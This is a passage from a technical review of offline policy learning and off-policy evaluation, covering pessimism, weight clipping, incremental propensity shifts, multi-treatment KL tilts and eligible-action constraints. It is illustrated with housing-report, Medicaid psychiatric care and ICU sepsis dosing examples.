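The theory also doesn't establish how well the learned policies should perform. *Regret* is the difference in value between the best policy in the family and the learned one. Zhao and colleagues describe bounding regret for stochastic policies with constraints as an open problem, and prove guarantees under stronger conditions instead. In one theorem, they show that regret shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ if the treatment probability is a convex function of the policy's coefficients and the coefficients are bounded. In another, they show that regret eventually vanishes, but not how fast, if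 scaling down all of a policy's treatment probabilities always gives another policy in the family. The policies in the experiments don't meet either theorem's conditions, because their probabilities follow an S-shaped curve in the coefficients.

### Penalising uncertainty

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate tends to favour policies with little data in the log, because their estimates are more often too high by chance. In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) give an example with two policies, where the better one is common in the log and the worse one is rare. With 1,000 people in the log, the learner picks the worse policy 36.5% of the time.

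Jin and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. Their *pessimistic policy learning* chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$, where the penalty $R(\pi)$ is large if the policy relies on actions that were rare in the log. A policy that uses an action with zero propensity scores minus infinity.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Suppose $R(\pi)$ is large enough that every policy's estimate is within $R(\pi)$ of its true value. Let $\hat\pi$ be the chosen policy and $\pi^*$ the best one. Then

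$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ had the highest penalised score. The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best policy, however badly the log covers the other policies. If the log covers the best policy poorly too, then by the same argument the learner still does nearly as well as any good policy that the log covers well.

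Jin and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no method can do better in general. But the constants are large. Suppose caseworkers had escalated a random half of 10,000 reports, and the software may only choose a cutoff on a single risk score, which is about the simplest kind of rule. For 95% confidence, the theorem's penalty is about 81 percentage points, and the bound is twice that, which makes it useless. Getting the bound below 10 points would take about 3.5 million reports.

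In practice, Jin and colleagues use much smaller penalties and choose their size by testing on held-out data. They built decision logs from 33 real classification datasets, using an algorithm that gradually concentrated on the actions that seemed to work. The pessimistic method beat the unpenalised one on many of these datasets, and the two were about equal when the algorithm had kept trying every action fairly often. In simulations where the log switched between favouring good and bad actions, a small penalty helped but a large one could hurt. When the best actions were very rare in the log, both methods learned poor policies.

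An odds cap of 1.5 stays the same however much data there is, so the software could never escalate more than 1.49% of noise complaints. Under pessimism, the penalty shrinks as the log grows, so with enough noise complaints the software could escalate all of them. Pessimism makes better use of the data if sampling error is the only problem, but it doesn't protect against errors that more data can't fix.

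Pessimism also requires the true propensities, which are available when software made the logged decisions but not when doctors or caseworkers did. Jin and colleagues leave the case of estimated propensities to future work and expect it to be difficult, because the error in an estimated propensity is hardest to judge for actions that rarely appear in the logs.

### Clipping the weights

Liu and colleagues change the estimator rather than restrict the choice of policy. They start from a doubly robust estimate, which uses a model to predict each person's outcome under the new policy, then corrects the model's errors using the weighted outcomes in the log. When a person's inverse propensity is above a threshold, they drop that person's correction and rely on the model alone. The truncation described earlier would keep the correction and cap its weight.

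Their main contribution is a formula for the threshold, which they work out separately for each candidate policy. It minimises

$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_i\frac{1}{p_i^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of people above the threshold, $p_i$ is the propensity of the action the new policy would take, and the sum covers people below the threshold who received that action. The first term bounds the bias from relying on the model, and the second reflects the variance of the weights.

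Suppose the candidate policy escalates every report, and the log has 1,000 noise complaints with a propensity of 1% and 9,000 other reports with a propensity of 50%. Keeping every correction gives a total of about 0.002, while dropping the corrections for noise complaints gives about 0.010, so the formula keeps them, with weights of 100. If the propensity for noise complaints were 0.1%, keeping their corrections would give about 0.020 and dropping them would still give about 0.010, so the formula would drop them. The estimate for all 1,000 noise complaints would then come from a model fitted to data in which about one of them was escalated.

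Clipping makes such an estimate steadier but doesn't make the policy safer. If the model overestimates the benefit of escalating noise complaints, the learned policy will still escalate them, whereas a pessimistic method would penalise that choice for its lack of examples. Liu and colleagues also assume that the propensities are known and all above some minimum, so their method doesn't apply to the buildings outside the city.

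They tested it on a randomised trial with 4,715 farming households, some of which attended a detailed information session about weather insurance. Assuming a profit of 100 RMB per sale and a cost of 15 RMB per session, the policy learned with clipping earned an estimated 46.71 RMB per household, compared with 46.12 RMB for the policy from an ordinary doubly robust estimate and 38.87 RMB for the one from inverse-probability weighting. The advantage over the doubly robust policy is small and comes from a single split of the data into training and test halves.

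### Hidden reasons behind logged choices

All of these methods assume exchangeability, which is often doubtful for human decisions. If a doctor prescribes a drug because a patient looks frail, and the log doesn't record the frailty, the drug's estimated effect includes differences between patients that existed before treatment. The learned policy also loses any good judgement behind the doctor's choice.

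In the earlier example, caseworkers escalated damp reports only from frightened callers. Software that escalated a random half of reports cut the repair rate from 70% to 55%, but escalating every report would return it to 70%. Here, a policy that matches the recorded propensities does worse than one that departs completely from them.

The cap fails because it measures the software's distance from the caseworkers' propensity given only the recorded facts. That propensity is 50%, so an odds factor of 1.5 looks modest. But when the caller's fear is also taken into account, caseworkers escalated either always or never, so the software's odds are infinitely far from theirs.

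Pessimism doesn't help either, because its penalty shrinks as the log grows while the bias stays the same. The learner then reaches the wrong answer with little estimated uncertainty. Clipping falls back on an outcome model with the same bias.

One remedy is to adjust the caseworkers' decisions instead of replacing them. Suppose the software receives each decision, keeps every escalation and escalates a random fifth of the remaining damp reports. The escalation rate is 60%, the same as with $\delta=1.5$, but every frightened caller still gets an inspector and landlords still fix 70% of the problems. The forecast from the log would be 72%, which is still wrong. But the software changes the action on only 10% of reports, so if each report's outcome depends only on its own action, the repair rate can't fall by more than 10 points, whatever the caseworkers' hidden reasons. The drawback is that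 a caseworker still has to judge every report.

Lin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments*, also adjust existing decisions. They cite Levis and colleagues (2024), who studied policies of this kind. Under these policies, the range of outcomes that hidden factors could produce shrinks to the observed outcome as the policy approaches no change. With the incremental shifts that Shen and colleagues studied, however, some uncertainty generally remains even at $\delta=1$.

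Lin and Syrgkanis consider treatments that come in amounts, such as drug doses, where an unrecorded factor affects both the dose and the outcome. They use an *instrument*, something that changes the dose but is unrelated to the unrecorded factor and affects the outcome only through the dose. Random assignment to a protocol that recommends higher doses is one example. A weak instrument leaves many possible curves relating dose to outcome. They aim to find a small change to each patient's dose that improves the average outcome whichever curve is correct.

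Their solution is to choose the possible curve $h$ with the smallest average squared slope, and to move each dose in the direction in which $h$ rises. Let $g$ be the true curve. Any mixture of $g$ and $h$ also fits the data, so moving from $h$ a little towards $g$ can't reduce the average squared slope. For a single drug this means

$$\mathbb E[g'(X)\,h'(X)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[h'(X)^2]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $X$ is the patient's current dose. The left-hand side is the rate at which the average outcome improves as the doses start to move.

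In the paper's example, the choice of curve determines whether the average outcome improves or worsens. The true curve is $3\cos x-\cos 2x$, but the instrument identifies only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 2. A common method picks the curve with the smallest average squared value, $\cos x+\cos 2x$. Following its slope worsens the average outcome at a rate of 0.5 per unit of change. The curve with the smallest average squared slope is $1.6\cos x+0.4\cos 2x$, and following its slope improves the average outcome at a rate of 1.6, although some patients on very low doses still end up slightly worse off.

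The guarantee covers only the average, and only for sufficiently small changes. It also requires the hidden factor to add the same amount to a patient's outcome at every dose. The damp reports don't meet that condition, because escalation raises the repair rate by 60 points for frightened callers but not for calm ones.

Randomising the logged decisions rules out hidden reasons for them and makes the propensities known. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) uses trials of phone apps, including a ten-day trial for people trying to quit smoking. The app decided at random, up to six times a day, whether to send a prompt. But with up to 60 decisions per person, the product of the weights becomes unstable.

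Their remedy is to mix the new policy with the behaviour policy, which has the most weight at the start. At decision $t$ of $T$, the new policy's share is $(t/T)^\alpha$. With 60 decisions and $\alpha=1$, that share is 1/60 at the first decision, 1/2 at the thirtieth and 1 at the last. Mixing moves each decision's density ratio towards 1 in proportion to the behaviour policy's share, so a ratio of 2 at the thirtieth decision becomes 1.5. Wolf and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that gives the highest lower confidence limit for the mixed policy's value, a form of pessimism about how far to depart from the log.

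They also observe that, without restrictions, the search for the best policy usually leads to one that treats people almost always or almost never, as happens with an unlimited $\delta$. They therefore set upper and lower limits on the treatment probabilities and penalise policies that come close to those limits. Mixing does not solve the problem of missing support. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the app could never have taken, so does the mixture, and the log still has no data on what would happen.

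## Six psychiatric care processes: shifting many treatments at once

Each decision so far has had two options, but many real actions have several parts. A clinic can follow up a patient after a hospital stay, keep them on an antidepressant and screen them for cancer, in any combination. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (Agniel, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) extends Kennedy's shift to such actions and applies it to six kinds of recommended care for people with serious mental illness.

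Six yes-or-no treatments can combine in $2^6=64$ ways. With a single treatment, the new odds always determine exactly one policy, which the analyst can calculate from one propensity score per person. With several treatments, many policies may match the same odds factors, or none may, and the analyst has to estimate the probabilities of whole combinations. A policy can still stay within the support of the behaviour policy, so positivity remains unnecessary.

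### One set of odds, many policies

In an example from Agniel and colleagues, 60% of a group of similar people receive neither of two treatments, 30% receive both, 5% receive only the first and 5% only the second. So 35% of the group receive each treatment. Doubling the odds of the first treatment raises its share to 51.9%, and tripling the odds of the second raises its share to 61.8%. These two target shares do not determine how many people receive both treatments.

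One way to settle this is to assign the treatments independently of each other. Agniel and colleagues instead choose the distribution closest to the observed one, among those that meet the targets and give zero probability to any combination outside the support. Closeness in the table is KL divergence. The density ratios follow from the probabilities in the paper.

| Treatments received | Observed | Closest in KL | Density ratio | Independent | Density ratio |
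|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 36.2% | 0.60 | 18.4% | 0.31 |
| Only the first | 5% | 2.1% | 0.42 | 19.8% | 3.97 |
| Only the second | 5% | 12.0% | 2.40 | 29.7% | 5.95 |
| Both | 30% | 49.8% | 1.66 | 32.0% | 1.07 |

Independent assignment makes one of the two rare combinations almost six times as likely and the other four times as likely, because it does not account for how often the two treatments go together. The KL solution makes no combination more than 2.4 times as likely. The average squared weight is 1.34 for the KL solution and 2.95 for independent assignment, so a log of 10,000 people would be about as informative as data on 7,500 people who had followed the KL policy, or 3,400 who had followed the independent one.

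The KL solution is an exponential tilt. If $\pi_a$ is the observed probability of combination $a$, and $a_k$ is 1 when the combination includes treatment $k$ and 0 otherwise, the new probability is

$$q_a=\pi_a\exp(\lambda_0+\lambda_1a_1+\dots+\lambda_ma_m).$$

The $\lambda$s are the numbers that make the probabilities add up to one and meet the odds targets. In the example, the tilt multiplies every combination by 0.60, those with the second treatment by a further 3.98, and those with the first by a further 0.69. The last factor is below one, even though the target is to double the odds of the first treatment, because most people who get one treatment also get the other. Tripling the odds of the second would by itself multiply the odds of the first by about 2.35, so the tilt has to reduce them to meet the target. Among people who don't receive the second treatment, the first becomes less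 common.

The tilt leaves the association between the treatments unchanged. In the observed data, the odds of receiving the second treatment are 6 among people who receive the first and 1/12 among people who don't, an odds ratio of 72. The tilt multiplies both odds by 3.98, so the ratio stays at 72, whereas independent assignment reduces it to 1.

This can affect the predicted outcome only if the treatments interact. If their effects add up, the average outcome depends only on how many people get each treatment, so every policy that meets the targets has the same value. If receiving both adds 10 points beyond the sum of their separate effects, the KL policy scores 1.8 points higher than the independent one, because an additional 17.7% of the population receives both.

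### Targets that no policy can meet

Suppose the housing office sends an inspector only if a caseworker has opened a file on the report. Two-thirds of reports get a file, and 20% get a visit. Multiplying the odds of a visit by six would raise visits to 60%, and halving the odds of a file would lower files to 50%. At least 10% of reports would then need a visit without a file, which never happens in the log. Agniel and colleagues use these numbers to show that a set of odds targets can be infeasible, whichever divergence is used to measure closeness.

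The targets are feasible only if some mixture of the treatment combinations in the support produces them. When every combination is possible, any set of finite odds factors gives feasible targets. When treatments exclude one another, even equal factors can fail. For example, if every patient takes exactly one of two drugs, no policy can raise the odds of both.

If a combination is rare instead of impossible, the targets become feasible, but the shift can be very large. Suppose caseworkers had sent inspectors without opening a file in 0.1% of cases. Meeting the same targets would raise that share to at least 10%, making the combination at least 100 times as likely, even though the odds of sending an inspector and the odds of opening a file each changed by no more than a factor of six. With a single treatment, an odds cap of $\Gamma$ also keeps every density ratio below $\Gamma$, but that does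 not hold here.

Limiting the change in each treatment's odds separately fails even without such conflicts. When treatments are independent, their density ratios multiply, as they do over a sequence of decisions. Doubling the odds of six rare treatments can therefore make the combination of all six almost 64 times as likely. To keep a learned policy close to the log, the office would need to cap the density ratio of the whole combination as well as the change in each treatment's odds.

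### Doubling twice

KL divergence is one of four measures of closeness that Agniel and colleagues compare. It is the only measure in the general class they study for which doubling the odds twice gives the same policy as quadrupling them once. Under KL divergence, each shift is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by an exponential. The product of two exponentials is another of the same form, so two doublings amount to a single tilt of the original distribution that quadruples the odds. Only one such tilt exists, so quadrupling the odds directly gives the same policy.

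With chi-squared divergence, the tilt multiplies each probability by a sum, $1+\lambda_0+\lambda_1a_1+\dots+\lambda_ma_m$, or by zero if that sum is negative. Applying two tilts in a row multiplies two such sums, which produces terms like $a_1a_2$ that a single tilt cannot contain. In the two-treatment example, doubling both odds twice leaves 11.1% of people with exactly one treatment, while quadrupling both at once leaves 12.5%. An office that raised its odds in yearly stages would therefore end up with a different policy from one that made the whole change at once.

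This makes KL more consistent, but it isn't a safety advantage. In the original example, with factors of 2 and 3, chi-squared gives a slightly smaller maximum density ratio than KL (2.15 compared with 2.40), partly by nearly eliminating one combination. The share of people who receive only the first treatment falls from 5% to 0.85%, and to 0.12% if the second factor rises from 3 to 3.2. A slightly larger factor would remove the combination.

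The choice of closeness measure may matter little for modest shifts. Agniel and colleagues simulated four interacting treatments and raised the odds of each by half. The true average outcomes under the four measures ranged from 2.854 to 2.879, a difference of less than 1%.

### Estimating whole combinations

Once the targets are feasible, identification requires only consistency and exchangeability, as in Kennedy's theorem. But exchangeability must now hold for every combination of treatments, so the records must include everything that affects both the outcome and any of the treatments.

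Estimation also requires the probability of each combination of treatments, given a person's characteristics. In a log of 10,000 people, each of the 64 combinations has an average of 156 people, before accounting for how people differ. With 20 treatments there are more than a million combinations, so most would never appear. A model can estimate the probabilities of rare or missing combinations, but its errors then affect both the policy and the weights. Agniel and colleagues' estimator, like Kennedy's, isn't doubly robust.

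The calculation also grows with the number of treatments. Finding the tilt requires finding only $m+1$ numbers, but checking them generally means summing over all $2^m$ treatment combinations. This is easy for six treatments, which have 64 combinations, but thirty treatments have over a billion. Agniel and colleagues suggest that a model in which each treatment depends directly on only a few others might make larger problems practical.

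Their theory also requires each treatment's probability to be exactly 0, exactly 1, or at least some minimum distance from both. If a treatment is possible but very rare for some people, they propose dropping its odds target for those people. Like trimming, this changes the question being answered, but it keeps everyone in the analysis.

In simulations with two to six treatments and 200 to 5,000 people, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 92.2% and 96.3% of the time. The simulated propensities depended on only two background variables and the earlier treatments, and every combination of treatments was possible. The results are encouraging for a few treatments but provide little evidence about actions with dozens of parts.

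### What better care might save

The six care processes come from quality standards for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They are taking antipsychotic drugs as prescribed, follow-up within 7 days and within 30 days of a psychiatric hospital stay, staying on antidepressants through the initial phase and through the continuation phase, and cervical cancer screening. Agniel and colleagues used the records of 159,466 New York beneficiaries with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, each eligible for at least one process. Eligible patients received the recommended care 44% to 75% of the time, depending on the process.

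The analysis adjusts for 66 characteristics recorded in the year before a qualifying diagnosis. It measures care in the following year and costs in the year after that. It multiplies the odds of every care process for which a patient is eligible by the same factor. For a patient with a 60% chance of receiving some form of care, doubling the odds raises the chance to 75%, and halving them lowers it to 43%.

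| Average yearly cost per person | Existing odds | Change if odds halve (standard error) | Change if odds double (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $33,174 | +$906 (146) | −$787 (142) |
| Inpatient | $22,571 | +$1,038 (144) | −$888 (140) |
| Outpatient | $10,603 | −$124 (18) | +$100 (14) |
| Mental health | $12,301 | +$274 (82) | −$185 (73) |

Doubling the odds would cut the total by an estimated 2.4%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about $509 to $1,065 per person. Inpatient costs would fall and outpatient costs would rise, which fits the idea that better routine care prevents some hospital stays. Mental health costs overlap with both categories.

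The total excludes pharmacy costs, although three of the six processes consist of staying on medication. It also excludes the cost of delivering the extra care in the year before. The saving therefore doesn't estimate a health system's overall gain. Patients who take their drugs and attend appointments may also be more stable in ways that don't appear in insurance claims. Agniel and colleagues derive a method for checking how much such hidden differences could matter, but don't report results from it for these patients.

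The two follow-up measures can produce infeasible targets. Anyone seen within 7 days has also been seen within 30, so a quarter of the 64 combinations are impossible. At the average rates of 58.2% and 75.3%, multiplying the odds of 7-day follow-up by more than about 2.2 while leaving 30-day follow-up unchanged would push the 7-day target above the 30-day rate, which is impossible. Applying the same factor to both avoids this, because the 30-day target then never falls below the 7-day one.

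The study is a modest test of shifting many treatments at once. Only one process applied to 55% of the patients, so for them the method reduces to Kennedy's original shift. For nearly three-quarters of those patients, that process was cervical cancer screening. Only 608 people were eligible for all six processes, or about 13 for each combination that the follow-up rule allows, so the estimates for them rely heavily on patterns among other patients.

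### A price for switching

The incremental shift also follows from an optimisation problem set out by de Aguas, in *Interpolated Stochastic Interventions Based on Propensity Scores, Target Policies and Treatment-Specific Costs*. Imagine drawing two treatments for each person, $a$ from the behaviour policy $\pi$ and $b$ from a target policy $\nu$, with a cost $c(a,b)$ for switching the person from $a$ to $b$. The aim is to change the joint distribution of the pairs so that it has a low average cost but stays close, in KL divergence, to independent draws. If $\beta$ is the weight on cost, the best joint distribution is

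$$\gamma(a,b)\propto\pi(a)\,\nu(b)\,e^{-\beta c(a,b)}.$$

The new policy is the distribution of $a$ under $\gamma$. Suppose there are two options, the target is to treat everyone, and any switch costs 1. Pairs that start with treatment keep a weight of $p$, while pairs that start without it have a weight of $(1-p)e^{-\beta}$. The new probability of treatment is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\beta}}=\frac{e^\beta p}{e^\beta p+1-p},$$

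which is Kennedy's shift with an odds factor of $e^\beta$.

The same formula works for any number of options. Suppose the office sends a letter for 90% of reports, phones the landlord for 9% and sends an inspector for 1%, and its target is 20%, 30% and 50%. If every switch costs 1, then $\beta=1$ raises inspections from 1% to 1.4%. As $\beta$ grows, the probabilities approach 84.9%, 12.7% and 2.4%, which are proportional to the old probabilities times the target ones. The policy never reaches the target because it still depends on the old probabilities. An option the office never uses stays at zero for every $\beta$, so the method needs no positivity assumption. De Aguas also defines a second family of policies that starts from the target instead, and this family does need the log to cover the target's actions.

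Raising the cost of switching someone to an inspection can increase the number of inspections. If that switch costs 2 and other switches still cost 1, the policy at $\beta=1$ sends inspectors to 1.8% of reports instead of 1.4%. The cost applies to correcting a choice that differs from the target, so the policy minimizes the total cost by choosing inspection more often in the first place. An office that wanted to save money on inspections would need a separate budget constraint.

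In principle, the analyst could treat the 64 combinations of care as 64 options. The formula would then always give exactly one policy, and no target could be infeasible. But the analyst would no longer choose how much the odds of each process change, and would still have to estimate the probability of every combination.

### Mixtures and small nudges

Some treatments are amounts, such as exposure to the chemicals in air pollution. For these, *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability density of each mixture $w$ by $\exp(\delta_1w_1+\dots+\delta_qw_q)$ and rescales. The new distribution has the same support as the old one, so positivity is again unnecessary. The numbers $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_q$ can be positive or negative, and they set the direction and strength of the shift.

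Searching for the best direction makes sense only if all the shifts are the same size, because otherwise a stronger shift could always look better. The same problem pushes an odds factor to extremes when it has no limit. Huang and colleagues measure a shift's size as approximately the average distance the mixtures would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

Shifts of the same size can differ greatly in how well the data support them. If the exposures follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance of the density ratio is $\exp(\delta^\top\Sigma\delta)-1$. Suppose two pollutants each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both averages by 0.71 gives a variance of 0.69. Raising one average by 1 while holding the other fixed is a shift of the same size, but the variance is about 192. With 10,000 records, the first estimate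 would be about as precise as one from 5,900 people living under the new distribution, and the second would be about as precise as one from 52 such people. If only one pollutant is harmful, the most useful shift is among the hardest to evaluate.

Estimating the joint density of several pollutants for each kind of person is also difficult. Huang and colleagues describe a way to avoid this. The density ratio equals $\exp(\delta^\top w)$ divided by the average of that quantity among people with the same characteristics, and an ordinary regression can estimate that average. This may work better in small samples, but their theoretical guarantees cover only the version that estimates the density.

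In *Policy learning for localized interventions from observational data*, Marmarelis, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) instead learn small, individual adjustments to the treatments people already receive. They limit the size of these adjustments with *optimal transport*, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. Errors in the policy's estimated effect then come only from predictions near the observed data. But an adjusted mixture of treatments may be one that nobody in the log received, so even small adjustments can still leave the support of the data. The method relies on outcomes changing gradually between similar mixtures.

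That assumption suits doses better than yes-or-no treatments, where the smallest change is to add or remove a whole treatment. Agniel and colleagues suggest handling yes-or-no treatments with a version of optimal transport that favours changing as few of each person's treatments as possible, but they leave it to future work.

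## Sepsis care: allowing only actions the hospital records can judge

Hospital staff treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and adjust the doses of both as the patient's condition changes. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, learned a policy for choosing these doses from MIMIC-III, a database of American intensive-care records.

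The data cover 14,971 patients. For every four-hour period, up to 20 per patient, the records give 44 measurements and the doses of both treatments. Each treatment has five dose levels, making 25 combinations. The outcome is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is the percentage of patients who survive. Twenty decisions with 25 options each allow about $9\times10^{27}$ courses of treatment, and the records contain almost none of them. Researchers call learning from such a log *offline reinforcement learning*.

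### Extrapolation error

Many methods for this problem learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the long-run outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the learned policy. They fit it to the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1.

*Extrapolation error* is the error in these predictions for actions that the log barely contains. The model estimates their value from other actions, and the maximum then selects the highest estimate. Suppose all 25 dose combinations would give a patient an 80% chance of survival, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 25 estimates would average about 90%. In practice the errors are largest for rare doses, so the highest estimate often belongs to one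 of them. That estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous decision, and the error spreads backwards. An offline algorithm cannot correct the error by trying the dose on new patients.

### Losing patients from a weighted estimate

A value function usually assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant about a patient's past. Liu and colleagues doubt that hospital measurements do, so they use weighted outcomes instead:

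$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i\min(W_i,M)\,R_i}{\sum_i\min(W_i,M)},$$

where $R_i$ is the patient's outcome, $W_i$ is the product of the density ratios for all their decisions, and $M$ is a cap of 1,000.

An optimiser can exploit this estimate too. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and 90% of them survive, while half are severely ill and 50% of them survive, whatever doses they receive. Every policy then has a true value of 70%. But if a policy gives severely ill patients doses that none of them received in the log, their weights are all zero. The estimate then covers only the mildly ill and rises to 90%, even though the policy would still have to treat both groups. Liu and colleagues call this *propensity overfitting*.

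Long sequences make this easier. An operation might cure half of patients and leave the rest needing 20 further yes-or-no decisions, with a bad outcome whatever is decided. There are about a million ways to make those decisions, so a log of 10,000 patients misses most of them. If a policy operates and then follows a sequence that isn't in the log, the estimate of its value gives every recorded failure a weight of zero, and the operation appears to cure every patient.

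Testing on held-out patients doesn't reliably expose the problem, because the policy can avoid the same kinds of patient in the held-out data. Penalising variance doesn't reliably expose it either, because dropping a small group of patients barely changes the variance.

### Which actions are eligible

Allowing only actions whose propensity exceeds some minimum does not ensure that the records contain enough data to evaluate them. If a dose has a propensity of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 similar patients received it. A policy could still choose that dose for all 20, and none of them would then contribute to the estimate.

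The clinicians' propensities are also unknown. Almost every patient's set of measurements is unique, so a model has to estimate the propensities from other patients. Liu and colleagues used the 100 nearest patients, some of whom may not be similar at all. Applying a minimum to these estimates can allow doses that no comparable patient received and forbid doses that some did.

Their own method allows a dose only if someone within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the patient received it. For a patient with measurements $x$, the eligible actions are

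$$A(x)=\{a:\ \text{the log contains some }(x_i,a)\text{ with }\operatorname{dist}(x,x_i)\le\delta\}.$$

The algorithm sets the probability of all other doses to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then adjusts the policy to increase the weighted estimate minus a penalty for variance, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

This guarantees some weight in each neighbourhood. Each eligible dose was given to at least one nearby patient, and a density ratio is at least the new policy's probability, because the old probability is at most 1. If the new policy's probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the density ratios around any logged patient therefore add up to at least $1-25\,\delta L$.

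That bound is positive only if $\delta L$ is below 0.04. At $\delta=0.6$, one of the distances tested, this requires that a probability change by less than about 6.7 percentage points per unit of distance, which the algorithm doesn't enforce. The bound also covers only one decision at a time, while a single ratio of zero anywhere in a sequence removes the patient. The method also doesn't cap the density ratio, because a dose is eligible if even one nearby patient received it.

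### Results for tumours and sepsis

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on a simulator of brain tumours, where a policy decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The logged decisions followed a nine-month schedule 70% of the time and were otherwise random, so the scheduled action always had a propensity of 85% and the alternative 15%. A minimum propensity of 10% would allow both actions every month, and a minimum of 20% would allow only the scheduled one.

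Random treatment scores 0 in this test, and the best policy found by experimenting in the simulator scores 100. Restricting the policy to eligible actions scored 95.9, requiring a minimum propensity scored 77.0, and the schedule scored 68.1. Two methods based on value functions, BCQ and PQL, scored 13.6 and 19.6, more than 70 points below their estimated scores. In a version of the test where the recorded state contained everything relevant, PQL scored 100.0 and the restriction to eligible actions scored 89.5.

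Nobody could test the learned sepsis policies on patients, so the results are weighted estimates from 2,995 held-out records. An estimate's effective sample size is the number of patients treated under the new policy that would give the same precision.

| Policy | Estimated survival | 5th to 95th percentile | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 92.3% | 90.9–95.8% | 437 |
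| Minimum estimated propensity | 90.2% | 87.2–93.3% | 298 |
| Variance penalty alone | 86.9% | 83.5–89.7% | 289 |
| PQL | 27.0% | 13.4–42.5% | 218 |
| BCQ | 25.6% | 7.9–41.9% | 207 |
| Clinicians | 81.1% | 79.8–82.2% | 2,995 |

Eligible actions scored only about 2 points higher than the minimum-propensity rule. When Liu and colleagues repeated the study with two other models of the clinicians' propensities, the estimate for eligible actions fell to 86.4% and 88.8%, so the choice of propensity model mattered more than the choice between these rules. BCQ and PQL scored low partly because of when training stopped. Selecting the best version saved during training raised their estimates to 82.7% and 84.4%.

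Widening the distance $\delta$ from 0.4 to 1.0 raised estimated survival in the training data from 91.6% to 99.1%. In the test data, the estimate peaked at 91.5% when $\delta$ was 0.8, and the effective sample size fell from 1,278 to 543 as $\delta$ increased from 0.4 to 1.0.

Every policy in the table had to reach an effective sample size of 200 on separate validation data. Without that rule, PQL had the highest estimated survival, 96.3%, but its effective sample size was only 1.27.

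The 92.3% figure is not a forecast for a real hospital. About 19% of the test patients died, but in the training data, patients who died carried only 2.8% of the total weight under the eligible-actions policy and 0.1% under the minimum-propensity rule. Better treatment would reduce their share, but so would giving little weight to the sickest patients. The estimates also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doses and survival.

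### One patient, three doses

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, classify offline reinforcement learning restrictions by what they compare. A *density constraint* limits a divergence, such as KL, between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. A *support constraint* forbids only actions whose propensity is zero or below a small threshold.

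Suppose 1,000 patients were in the same state. Clinicians gave 900 of them dose A, 90 dose B and 10 dose C, so the propensities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Recorded survival was 70% for A, 75% for B and 90% for C. The table shows the policy that maximises estimated survival under each limit, and how it would perform if dose C's true survival rate were 90% or 60%.

| Limit | A | B | C | Survival if C is 90% | Survival if C is 60% |
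|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 70.65% | 70.35% |
| Odds cap of 1.5 | 85.7% | 12.8% | 1.5% | 70.94% | 70.49% |
| KL at most 0.1 | 79.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 72.15% | 69.94% |
| Support | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

Under the support constraint, patients get the full benefit of dose C if the estimate is right, but survival falls by about ten percentage points if it is wrong. If the true survival rate were 60%, there would still be a 4.6% chance that nine or more of the ten patients survived. An optimiser comparing 20 such doses would have a 61% chance of finding at least one with that many survivors.

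In a series of decisions, the log must also cover the states a policy leads to. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) measures coverage by dividing how often each combination of state and action occurs under the policy by how often it occurs in the log, and taking the largest ratio. For a first decision like this one, always choosing dose C already gives a ratio of 100, and the support constraint doesn't limit how large the ratio can be.

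The density constraint reproduces the clinicians' faults. It leaves 79% of patients on the dose with the lowest estimated survival, and would do so even if a million records confirmed the estimates. Mao and colleagues prove that a policy within a divergence limit set by $\epsilon$ can beat the behaviour policy by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is informative only if $\sqrt\epsilon$ is below 0.005, so the example is better evidence of the problem than the theorem is.

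Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect these restrictions through one formula:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha}\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

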